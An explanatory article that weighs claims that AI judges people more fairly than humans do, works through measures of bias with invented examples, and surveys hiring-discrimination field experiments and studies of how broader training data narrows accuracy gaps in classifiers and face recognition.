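# Whether AI decides with less bias than people, and what broad training data contributes

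## The claim that AI is fairer than people, and how bias is measured

Bias, in decisions about people, is a systematic tendency to favor or disfavor members of a group. Field experiments have documented it in human hiring for decades. Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs trained to predict text and then adapted to answer questions and carry out tasks. Employers now use them to sort job applications, and some judges consult them. Some developers and vendors say that LLMs judge people more fairly than people do, partly because a model learns from far more varied material than any one person could read or experience. Critics expect the opposite because that material is human writing, which contains human prejudice. The two sides are often talking about different quantities, since bias can be measured in several ways and a decision-maker can do well on one measure and badly on another.

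### What Altman and Amodei have claimed

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made the claim in several forms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on the Future of AI* (2023) records his onstage interview with the journalist Emily Chang at a technology summit that year. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* quotes him citing "a recent study" in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was "less biased on implicit-bias tests than humans," even humans who thought they had trained themselves to do well. Altman gave no author, title or test, so readers cannot identify the study or tell which people took the test and how the researchers gave it to GPT-4.

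The Implicit Association Test, the best-known implicit-bias test in psychology, times how quickly a person sorts words and faces when one group shares a response key with pleasant words and another with unpleasant ones. A text model has no comparable reaction time, so anyone who gives it such a test has to measure something else, such as its choice of words. Whether the human and machine scores are then on the same scale is an open question.

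By May 2024 Altman was more guarded. Eastwood's *Sam Altman believes AI will change the world (and everything else)* reports a discussion at MIT in which Altman acknowledged that GPT-4 was biased but said that AI can be less biased than people and does not have the "same psychological flaws."

The fullest statement of this claim came at a Federal Reserve conference on bank capital in July 2025. Anil Kashyap, of the University of Chicago's business school, asked what Altman would tell people who feared that credit-scoring models would pick up unwanted patterns. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), Altman calls the subject "deeply outside my area of expertise" but gives two reasons for optimism. The first is that a user can tell a language model in ordinary words to ignore certain factors in a decision, and it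 will generally comply. The second is that people are "quite biased," whereas AIs are "dispassionate and unemotional." Altman concluded that AI, "correctly built," could become "a significant debiasing force in many industries." Altman was predicting what well-built systems could do and offered no measurements of existing ones.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a related argument about courts in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The law aims to be impartial, he writes, but it relies on imprecise standards such as "cruel and unusual punishment," which people interpret with bias, favoritism or arbitrariness. Ordinary software could never apply such standards, but Amodei considers AI the first technology able to make fuzzy judgments "in a repeatable and mechanical way." He envisions AI assisting judges, not replacing them. Researchers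 could also inspect the AI for hidden biases using techniques that look inside a model, which nobody can do with a judge. Amodei calls these ideas "somewhat vague" and possibly "unrealistically utopian," and he takes seriously the worry that AI will discriminate.

Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a US magistrate judge in Colorado, answers Amodei directly in *More than data*: "Impartiality alone doesn't guarantee justice." She points to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal school segregation in the United States. Thurgood Marshall won it by attacking decades of precedent, and a system that applied those precedents evenly would have ruled the other way. The objection does not dispute Amodei's factual premise, because a court could become more impartial in his sense and still apply an unjust rule to everybody.

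Mystal (2026) argues in *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?* that AI judges will be as biased as human ones because they can only reproduce the racism that people have put into the justice system. Mystal adds that no one can program a machine to be fair when "we humans don't even agree on what 'fair' is." The main evidence concerns a risk-scoring system of an older kind than LLMs, so it does not settle how an LLM would behave. But Mystal also insists that any judgment of AI must consider how the present courts treat people, a comparison that enthusiasts for AI want too.

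### Consistency, prejudice and breadth

Three separate claims run together in these statements, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The claim of consistency is that a model gives similar results in similar cases. Amodei makes this claim when he uses the word "repeatable". Consistency is valuable where outcomes would otherwise depend on which official handles the file. But it is compatible with any amount of prejudice, since a screener who deducts ten points from every applicant with a foreign-sounding name is perfectly consistent. Language models are also not automatically consistent, because they ordinarily choose their words partly at random, and a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer. Consistency can also be harmful. If a thousand employers rely on one model, an applicant whom it underrates faces the same mistake at every one, whereas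 a thousand recruiters would make somewhat different mistakes.

The claim that AI is less prejudiced than people means that group membership influences a model's judgments less than a person's. Altman's description of AI as "dispassionate" is an argument for this claim. Some human bias does come from hostility, loyalty to one's own group or a bad mood, and a program has no moods and no career to protect. But a person can also underrate a group without any emotion, from having absorbed a picture of who does which job. A program that learns from text can acquire the same picture, so its lack of emotion removes only some sources of bias.

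The argument from breadth is that a model is fairer because its training data is so varied. A recruiter knows a few towns, a few firms and a few hundred colleagues, and generalizes from them. A model trained on text from many countries and walks of life should, on this argument, depend less on any one group's assumptions. In the statements above, Altman and Amodei instead cite obedience to instructions, the absence of emotion and repeatability, none of which requires broad data. If a model did turn out to be fairer than people, the breadth of its data would be one of several possible explanations, and the way developers train models makes it hard to separate from the others.

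### Pre-training, post-training and the breadth of data

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the program processes a very large body of text and repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the text's actual continuation slightly more probable. (Models that handle pictures may instead learn to match images with captions.) The program learns grammar, facts and styles of argument because they improve its predictions. For the same reason, it learns any patterns in the text about which people do what. Training pushes the program to match the text, whether or not the text is accurate or fair. This stage produces a base model, which continues a passage plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

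Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on selected examples of good answers, and then on feedback, typically from people who compare two answers and mark the better one. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023), Altman says that this stage needs "much less data" than pre-training and that researchers understood it less well. Companies also decide at this stage how their models should talk about groups of people. MIT's *President Sally Kornbluth and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discuss the future* (2024) quotes Altman as saying at MIT that OpenAI could get GPT-4 to follow "a given set of values," which was a result of post-training. He then asked who should choose the values. An improvement from this stage reflects such choices, and the variety of the original text may have had little to do with it.

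The depth of the improvement is disputed. *Quantifying ChatGPT's gender bias*, from AI as Normal Technology, found that GPT-4 did only marginally better than GPT-3.5 on a test of gender stereotypes. Its explanation is that post-training corrects explicit bias, meaning bias in what the model writes, while stereotypical correlations from pre-training remain and affect its output when it reasons poorly. Both models are old and their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the distinction between a model's output and its learned associations applies to any model that is pre-trained and then post-trained.

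Breadth of training data means how many sources, groups, languages and viewpoints the data covers. Size is a different property. A developer who adds a billion pages from the same kind of English-language website has made the data much larger and hardly any broader. A simple model of averaging shows why the difference matters. Suppose that each of *n* sources contains an estimate of how well some group performs at a job, and that each estimate is off for two reasons: an error *b* that all sources share, and an error of the source's own, with variance σ² and correlation ρ between any two sources. The expected squared error of the average is then

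b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

Adding more sources of the same kind raises *n*, which shrinks only the last term, while adding sources of a different kind lowers ρ, the degree to which they err together. If σ is 10 points, ρ is 0.5 and *b* is zero, a hundred sources give a typical error of about 7.1 points, and so do ten thousand. A hundred more varied sources, with ρ at 0.1, give 3.3. If all the sources also share an error of 5 points, the typical error rises to 6.0, and adding more sources or more varied ones doesn't reduce the shared part.

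The formula is only a rough guide, because language models do not literally average opinions, and a view that people have written down more often counts for more in training. But it allows the breadth argument to be checked against evidence. Broad data should help against errors peculiar to a time, place or profession, but there is no obvious reason it would help against a prejudice common to most of what people have written.

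### Measures of bias in one pool of applicants

The measures of bias are easiest to tell apart with numbers. In this invented example, 200 people apply for a job, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Fifty applicants in group A and 32 in group B would do the job well, though in real life the truth about each applicant is never known. A screening program reads each file with every mention of group removed and marks it strong or weak, and the employer interviews everyone marked strong. In group A, the program marks 50 files as strong, and 40 of those applicants are capable. In group B, it marks 20 as strong, and 16 of those applicants are capable.

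*Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of a group they belong to or seem to belong to. Researchers test for it by changing only the group cue in a file and seeing whether the decision changes. The cue is whatever indicates group membership to the decision-maker, such as a stated attribute, a name, a dialect or a photograph. The test is called a correspondence experiment when researchers send employers matched fictitious applications, and a paired audit when they run it on a model. The imaginary program passes this test because it never receives the cue.

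*Adverse impact* is a substantially lower selection rate for one group, regardless of intent. It is usually measured by the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Here the ratio is 20% divided by 50%, or 0.4, well below the 0.8 threshold under which a hiring process invites scrutiny under US regulators' four-fifths rule. The callback gap, which is the difference between the two rates in percentage points, is 30 points in this pool but would be zero in a paired audit of the same program. Both figures are correct because the audit isolates the effect of the cue, while the raw gap also includes every other difference between the files, including some that earlier discrimination may have produced.

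A program is *calibrated* if its scores mean the same thing for everyone. Of the applicants with a strong mark, 80% are capable in group A (40 of 50) and 80% in group B (16 of 20). Of those with a weak mark, 20% are capable in each group (10 of 50 and 16 of 80), so the program is perfectly calibrated.

The *false positive rate* is the share of people without a given quality whom the decision-maker wrongly judges to have it. Group A has 50 applicants who would do the job badly, and 10 of them get an interview, a rate of 20%. In group B the figure is 4 of 68, or about 6%. Unsuitable applicants from group A are thus more than three times as likely to get an interview as those from group B. The opposite error is rejecting a capable applicant, which happens to 20% of the capable applicants in group A and half of those in group B. The setting determines which error harms the person being judged.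 A false positive in hiring helps the applicant, but when a court predicts who will reoffend, it can put someone who would not have reoffended in jail.

An employer concerned about the impact ratio might instead interview 35 people from each group. The employer would choose 35 of group A's 50 strong files at random, and take all 20 of group B's strong files plus another 15 drawn from its weak ones. A third employer might toss a coin to decide whether to interview each applicant. The table shows the results expected on average.

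| Measure | Blind program | 35 from each group | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership affects the decision | No | Yes | No |
| Impact ratio | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| False positive rate, A and B | 20% and 6% | 14% and 24% | 50% and 50% |
| Capable applicants turned down, A and B | 20% and 50% | 44% and 41% | 50% and 50% |
| Capable among those interviewed, A and B | 80% and 80% | 80% and 54% | 50% and 32% |

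The coin does well on most of the fairness measures but is useless for hiring, so a bias score needs a measure of accuracy beside it. Selecting equal numbers from each group corrects the impact ratio, but it requires treating the groups differently, and the false positive rates now differ in the opposite direction. Researchers have proved that some conflicts of this kind are unavoidable when the groups' underlying rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Choosing between the columns is a value judgment, as Mystal's remark about disagreement over "fair" implies, but people who disagree can still measure each quantity.

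The pool also limits Altman's first reason for optimism. If a lender instructs a model to ignore race and it does so completely, the result is something like the blind program, with no disparate treatment but possibly a very low impact ratio. Even that assumes the model cannot infer group membership from an address or a school. Real data adds another difficulty, because nobody has the true list of capable applicants. Employers have supervisors' ratings and courts have arrest records, and if those are skewed, a score can look calibrated while repeating the skew.

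*Stereotypical association* is a learned link between a group and a trait or role. Unlike all of the above, it involves no decision about an applicant. Researchers might ask a model to assign the words "manager" and "clerk" to names typical of groups A and B, and count how often the pairing follows the stereotype. A model could often follow the stereotype and still mark all 200 files identically after the names are swapped, because the files contain enough information to outweigh the association. Another could give unbiased answers to questions about groups but still mark the files unequally. Altman's 2023 remark concerned implicit-bias tests, which measure association, so a good result on them would not show that GPT-4 made fairer decisions about loans or jobs.

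### What a comparison with people needs

To test whether AI is fairer than people, researchers need to have people and models judge the same cases, then measure bias in both the same way. Without a human benchmark, meaning a measurement of people on the same or a comparable task, the results may be informative about the model but cannot show that it is fairer than people.

Much of what companies publish about bias does not compare AI with people. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports a 30% reduction in political bias, but the baseline was OpenAI's previous models. In another OpenAI study, a sound paired audit, researchers sent ChatGPT identical queries under usernames with different gender, racial and cultural associations and found that the names had very little influence overall. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias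 than all of us* goes further, and justifying it would require sending the same queries, under the same names, to human respondents.

Even when a study includes people, its design can skew the comparison. The participants should be the people who would otherwise make the decision, because a model that is less biased than student volunteers may still be more biased than experienced loan officers. They should have the same information as the model, since a recruiter who sees a photograph gets a cue to group membership that a text-only model does not. The stakes should also be similar to those of the real decision, because people who suspect they are in a study of discrimination may discriminate less than they do at work.

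Chance also limits how precisely these gaps can be compared. Suppose researchers send employers 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and about a quarter receive a positive reply. The margin of error on the callback gap is then roughly 3.8 percentage points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000)). If they test a model on the same number of separate applications, the margin on the difference between the human gap and the model's gap is about 5.4 points. A human gap of 4 points and a model gap of 1 point would be statistically indistinguishable. Researchers can reduce the model's share of this uncertainty by running each application twice with only the name changed, so that differences in quality between applications cancel out. They cannot easily do that with a recruiter, who may remember the application.

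The right comparison also depends on the proposed use. For a lender that wants to automate its decisions, the comparison is between the model and the loan officer. Testing Amodei's proposal means comparing judges who have the aid with judges who don't, because a judge may follow the tool's advice for some defendants and overrule it for others.

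## How much people discriminate in the same decisions

Researchers have measured human discrimination most extensively in hiring, because employers respond to fictitious applications. Ordinary employment records cannot show whether discrimination caused a difference in interview rates. If Black applicants get fewer interviews than white applicants with the same education, the cause could be something the recruiters saw but the researcher did not, such as a long gap between jobs or a careless cover letter. In a correspondence experiment, the researcher writes the applications and so knows everything in them.

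### How a correspondence experiment works

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes an experiment in Boston and Chicago that set the pattern for most later work. The economists took real résumés from two job websites, removed the names and contact details, and sorted the résumés into stronger and weaker groups. They used Boston résumés as templates for Chicago and vice versa, substituting local schools and employers.

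To signal race, they then picked first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other, based on the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979. They also asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names in the birth records, because many people did not associate them with Black people.

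For each newspaper job advertisement, the team usually sent four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly chose one stronger and one weaker résumé to carry Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha Washington, and gave the other two white-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh. Each group of applicants had its own voicemail number, which helped the team match each employer's call to a résumé.

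Drawing the name at random isolates its effect. The same résumé goes out sometimes under a white name and sometimes under a Black one, so over thousands of applications the two sets have the same average education and experience. If employers' response rates to the two sets differ by more than chance would produce, the names caused the difference. In an older method, researchers sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew what the study was about, which could affect how they behaved.

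Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés to employers, who called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. An applicant needed about 10 applications per callback with a white name and about 15 with a Black name. The researchers estimated that a white name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate for white names from 8.5% to 10.8%. For Black names, the rate rose from 6.2% to 6.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Employers who described themselves as equal opportunity employers treated Black applicants no better than other employers did.

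### The gap at large companies

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer only a few résumés, too few to draw conclusions about any particular company. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, applied repeatedly to 108 of the largest US employers, sampling up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each, every one in a different county. They sent each vacancy up to eight applications, in pairs with one Black and one white name, for a total of about 83,600. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

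*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), an audit of language models, attributes a lower figure to this experiment, a gap of 1.6 points within employers. The original article's headline figure is 2.1, and averaging the gaps measured separately inside each of 103 companies gives 1.9. The discrepancy affects comparisons with AI because the oldest model in the audit favored white names by 2.12 points, which is more than the human gap if that gap is 1.6 and about the same if it is 2.1.

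The companies differed greatly. After removing variation due to chance, Kline and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of the racial gap across companies at 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the fifth that discriminated least accounted for under 5%. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected about one of those identifications to be wrong. Those companies accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts, and car dealers and retailers were prominent among them. In a follow-up paper, *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) sorted 97 employers into four grades, which explained nearly half of the variation in the gaps.

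Many companies discriminated mildly against Black applicants, and a minority did so severely. The researchers estimate that at least 61% of the companies discriminated to some degree, or at least 40% on the most cautious assumptions. The data are even consistent with every company favoring white names at least slightly.

One of the strongest predictors of a small racial gap was centralized hiring, which the researchers measured by how few phone numbers a company used to call applicants back. They suggest that formal rules in such companies may replace the discretion of individual managers. Centralized companies may differ in other ways, but the correlation fits the idea that some discrimination arises when individual managers use their own judgment.

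### Bias and noise

Bias and noise are different faults in judgment. For example, one judge might usually give burglars two years in prison and another four, while both add six months if the burglar belongs to group B. The extra six months is bias, a slant the judges share. The two-year difference between them is noise, which is inconsistent treatment of similar cases. Noise can also come from a single judge, who might sentence the same burglar differently on Monday and on Friday.

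The hiring data contain both. Treat each company's gap as a shared slant μ plus a deviation of its own, with standard deviation τ across companies. The typical size of a company's gap, in whichever direction, is then

√(μ² + τ²).

For race, the average gap (μ) is 2.1 points and the standard deviation (τ) is 1.9, so the typical size is 2.8. For gender, Kline and colleagues found an average gap of almost exactly zero but a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so the typical size is 2.7. The gender gaps were about as large as the race gaps by this measure, but they ran in both directions and canceled out, so the averages alone would make these employers look biased by race and fair by gender. Clothing retailers favored women by about 6 points, while two wholesalers of durable goods favored men by more than 3. Many other companies had hardly any gender gap.

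These differences between companies were stable, though the word "noise" suggests passing moods. A company with a large gap in one wave of applications tended to have a large gap in later waves and in other states. The experiment provides less evidence about how much one recruiter's judgments vary, because no recruiter judged the same application twice.

Individual job advertisements give a rougher picture. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, 8.4% of advertisers called back more white than Black applicants, and 3.5% did the reverse. The remaining 88% treated the two groups equally, nearly always by calling nobody. The 3.5% may not have preferred Black applicants, because the four résumés also differed in other ways and an employer who ignored race would sometimes have liked a Black applicant's best. But if employers as a group had not favored white applicants, the two percentages would have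 been about the same.

If one consistent model replaced all the recruiters at these 108 companies, most of the variation between companies would disappear, but the bias they share might not. Applicants would also lose the second chances they get when employers make different mistakes. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that the rejections in Kline and colleagues' data followed the pattern expected if employers decided independently.

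### The pooled figures and how to read them

In their meta-analysis *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021) combined the results of 306 correspondence experiments, with more than 900,000 fictitious applications in total. The experiments came from 169 articles published between 2005 and 2020. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a discrimination ratio by dividing the minority group's rate of positive responses by the majority group's. A ratio of 0.75 means that minority applicants received 25% fewer positive responses.

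*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) uses the later journal version of this meta-analysis as its main human benchmark for language models. According to its summary of the meta-analysis, Black applicants receive 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, disabled applicants receive 41% fewer than applicants without a disability, and women receive 4% more than men.

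Wang and colleagues report these figures as natural logarithms of the ratios, and the figure for Black applicants is −0.379. To undo the logarithm, raise *e* (about 2.718) to that power:

e^(−0.379) ≈ 0.685, and 1 − 0.685 = 0.315, or about 32% fewer.

In the same way, −0.530 becomes a ratio of 0.589, or 41% fewer, and +0.040 becomes 1.041, or 4% more. Researchers use logarithms because plain ratios are lopsided. If one employer calls back half as many women as men and another calls back twice as many, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their average is 1.25, which suggests a preference for women. The logarithms, −0.693 and +0.693, average to zero.

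Pooling also narrows the margin of error. The standard error of a log ratio depends mainly on the number of callbacks, and Bertrand and Mullainathan's nearly 5,000 résumés produced only 157 for Black names and 235 for white ones. If the callbacks were independent of one another, the log ratio of −0.40 has a standard error of about 0.10, which gives a 95% range of about 19% to 45% for the reduction in callbacks for Black names.

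The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference, as the racial gap shows.

| Source | Ratio, Black to white | Fewer positive responses | Log ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 0.67 | 33% | −0.40 | 3.2 |
| Lippens and colleagues, journal version | 0.68 | 32% | −0.38 | not applicable |
| Kline and colleagues | 0.92 | 8% | −0.09 | 2.1 |

On the log scale, the pooled gap is more than four times as large as the gap at big US companies. This is partly because Kline and colleagues' applicants heard back far more often than Bertrand and Mullainathan's, and a loss of 2 or 3 points is a smaller share of 25% than of 10%. Kline and colleagues also suggest that very large employers may discriminate less than others. A 2017 meta-analysis of US field experiments by Quillian and colleagues, which they cite, found a gap in between. White applicants received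 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, which means Black applicants received 26% fewer (1 − 1/1.36). Anyone who compares a model with "human recruiters" should say which recruiters, and whether the gap is in points or percentages.

The 4% advantage for women is an average over employers and occupations, so it can hide differences among them. Kline and colleagues' data show that an average can be near zero even when some companies favor men and others favor women.

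### What the experiments leave open

*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) points out that a gap in callbacks need not produce an equal gap in employment, because an applicant who misses an interview loses a job only if the interview would have led to an offer. The paper also cites research from 2020 that found larger differences between majority and minority applicants at the offer stage than at the callback stage, so the loss could also be greater than the callback gap suggests. Correspondence experiments also miss jobs that people find through friends and relatives.

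Names may signal social class as well as race. If employers associate "Lakisha" with poor families, part of the gap is a class penalty. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this and found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the average education of mothers who gave their children that name. Kline and colleagues likewise found no clear differences between first names within the same race and sex, so class probably doesn't explain most of the gap. But the measured gap is not the average effect of being Black, because many Black Americans do not have distinctively Black names, and some recruiters may not notice a name or infer anything from it.

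The experiments show even less about motive. An employer might dislike Black applicants, expect customers to dislike them, or believe that they are less productive on average, and the callback gap would look the same. This limits how much the human figures can add to the argument from breadth, because wider knowledge might correct a recruiter's false belief about a group but would do much less against hostility, and callback rates do not separate the two. Because the applicants are invented and never start work, these studies measure disparate treatment, but not whether recruiters pick the most capable people.

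Software may have made some of the decisions in the newer data. Of Kline and colleagues' 108 companies, 83 took applications through an outside platform, and the vendors of such platforms often advertise automated screening. The racial gap varied much less across platforms (a standard deviation of 0.6 points) than across companies (1.9 points). Software is therefore unlikely to explain most of the differences between companies, although it could still have contributed to the gap at all of them.

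Both experiments described in detail here took place in the United States. Their results are a poor guide to how employers in other countries treat the groups that face prejudice in those countries, and to decisions other than hiring. *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026) compared hiring with rental housing across correspondence experiments from 2000 to 2024. Racial and ethnic discrimination was about 15% stronger in hiring, but discrimination against people from disadvantaged social backgrounds was about 43% stronger in housing, where a landlord bears the risk of unpaid rent.

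## When more varied data narrows gaps in accuracy

The best argument for broad training data is that it should improve accuracy. A program trained on few members of a group tends to make more mistakes about that group, even if nobody who produced the data was prejudiced, and adding examples should reduce those mistakes. This argument is more modest than the hope that many sources will cancel out one another's prejudices, and it is easier to test.

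### What extra examples can fix

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's average error on a group into three parts. *Noise* is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because the recorded information does not fully determine the outcome. The other two parts describe what would happen if a developer trained the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random sample. *Bias*, a technical term here that does not refer to prejudice, is the error that comes from the gap between the models' average prediction and the best possible one. It arises when the model is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. *Variance* is the error that comes from the spread of the individual models' predictions around their average, and it shrinks as the samples grow.

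If the error measure is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the parts simply add up:

error = noise + bias + variance.

The gap between two groups is then the sum of the gaps in each part. (For yes-or-no predictions the sum is less tidy, since scatter sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.)

In an invented example, a program predicts employees' performance review scores. Its developer has records of 10,000 employees from group A and 100 from group B. The program learns about each group separately, and its variance for a group is 5,000 divided by the number of records from that group. The last column shows the effect of collecting another 9,900 records from group B.

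| Part of the squared error | A, 10,000 examples | B, 100 examples | B, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Bias | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Total | 44.5 | 109 | 59.5 |

The extra records cut the gap between the groups from 64.5 to 15. The remaining gap consists of 10 from noise and 5 from bias, and no number of further examples would remove it. Reducing the noise would require the employer to record something new that predicts performance in group B, and reducing the bias would require the developer to use a more flexible model. If the developer had instead added 10,000 employees from group A, the gap would have grown slightly, to 64.75.

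In practice, developers usually train one model on data from all groups, which helps the smaller groups. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group, errors rose for both groups because neither model could learn from the other group's examples.

In their main test, a model used US census records, with gender left out, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 38.8% of the high-earning men and 44.8% of the high-earning women. As the researchers enlarged the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the difference between the two miss rates fell by 40%. By extending the curve, they estimated that a difference of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. One possible reason is that the census variables explain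 managers' pay better for men. If so, more detailed job categories would help more than data on more people.

A group's share of the data does not fully determine how accurately a model predicts for it. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the sample, and higher for White patients, who made up 71%.

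None of this helps if the recorded outcomes are themselves skewed, since extra records would only teach the model the skew more reliably.

### Face recognition as a test case

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, roughly balanced by gender and skin type. Microsoft's program mislabeled 20.8% of the darker-skinned women, Face++'s 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%. No program mislabeled more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. The gap was just as wide among South African members alone, whose pictures were the most consistent in pose and lighting, so poor photographs from the African parliaments do not explain it. Face++ mislabeled only 0.7% of the darker-skinned men, so dark skin alone does not explain the gap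 either. That program may have leaned toward labeling darker faces male.

The vendors had not disclosed their training data, so the audit could not establish that missing faces caused the errors. The companies' response is better evidence. All three released new versions within seven months, and Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, found that error rates for the darker-skinned women in the same photographs had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for these women, so industry-wide progress alone does not explain the improvement. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data and collected new images with attention to skin tone, gender and age. But it improved the classifier at the same time, so the effect of the data alone is unknown. The companies also knew which benchmark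 had exposed the errors, so they may have tuned their systems to it.

Errors in matching faces, a different task from guessing gender, can put an innocent person under suspicion. A face recognition program compares two photographs, calculates a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. If its developers trained it on few faces from some group, it may not have learned the features that distinguish that group's members, so photographs of different members get high scores. Because operators normally apply one threshold to everybody, the program then wrongly matches different people from that group more often, an error called a false positive.

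The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests commercial programs for such gaps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* analyzes the March 2025 results. Among the ten best-performing programs, the false positive rate was on average about 23 times as high for people born in West Africa as for people born in Eastern Europe. It was 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. With the top program, about one in 50 comparisons between two West African women over 65 produced a false match, compared with one in 15,000 between two Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

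Such extreme ratios are imprecise because narrow groups have less data and a photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice the company finds a ratio of only about 1.5 between racial groups.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples from searches of a large photo database. One program's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, while in another program no group's rate was more than 3 times that of Eastern European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which creates more chances for a false match, but roughly adjusting for this still leaves the first program's ratio at about 60. Since programs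 searching the same photographs differ so much, developers can evidently avoid the largest gaps.

It is less clear how far broader data would narrow the gaps. NIST attributes the gaps in false positive rates to training data that lacks diversity and to developers not training their programs to equalize those rates. Western programs have done better on white faces and East Asian programs on East Asian faces, as we would expect from the coverage argument. But the Federation of American Scientists also cites experiments in which balanced training sets did not produce equal performance, and some in which less balanced sets gave fairer results. Even when a dataset has equal numbers of faces from each group, the images can differ in other ways. One research collection had equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the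 picture.

The gaps also have not closed automatically as accuracy improved. Eight of the companies behind the 20 best programs had submitted at least four versions to NIST. Over time, the ratios by region, sex and age fell for Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing, rose for SenseTime, and were mixed for the other four.

False negatives, in which a program fails to match two photographs of the same person, vary much less between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* links them closely to image quality. An underexposed photograph of a dark-skinned person has lost information, so the resulting error is partly noise in Chen and colleagues' sense. Better lighting would reduce this error, but more training images could do little about it.

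People also recognize faces of their own race more accurately than those of other races, possibly because they have seen more of them. Some research finds current programs more accurate than the typical person. But NIST's ratios cover only programs, so we can't tell from them whether a program's gap between groups is larger or smaller than a border officer's.

### A billion Instagram pictures

Meta researchers have claimed that broad data can make image models fairer without deliberate balancing. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) trained models without labels on a billion randomly chosen public Instagram pictures. A sample of the pictures came from 192 countries. They compared these models with ones trained on ImageNet, a standard research collection of about 1.3 million pictures, mostly of objects.

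In one test, a model picked the most similar face from a database for each of nearly 3,000 faces, and the researchers checked whether the two had the same gender label. When the model was trained on ImageNet pictures, the labels matched for 62.1% of women and 93.0% of men. With Instagram pictures and the same training method and network design, they matched for 86.7% of women and 96.1% of men, so the gap fell from 31 points to 9. A much larger network, with 10 billion adjustable numbers, reduced the gap to 2 points. This is good evidence that broader coverage helps, but it does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because the Instagram collection was also far larger and contained many more pictures of people.

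A second test counted how often a model gave a face a degrading label, such as the name of an animal. An ImageNet model trained with labels did so for 1.8% to 6.0% of faces, depending on gender and skin tone. The Instagram model of the same design did so for at most 0.7%. But an ImageNet model trained without labels did so for at most 0.3%, so the improvement seems to come from training without labels rather than from the Instagram pictures.

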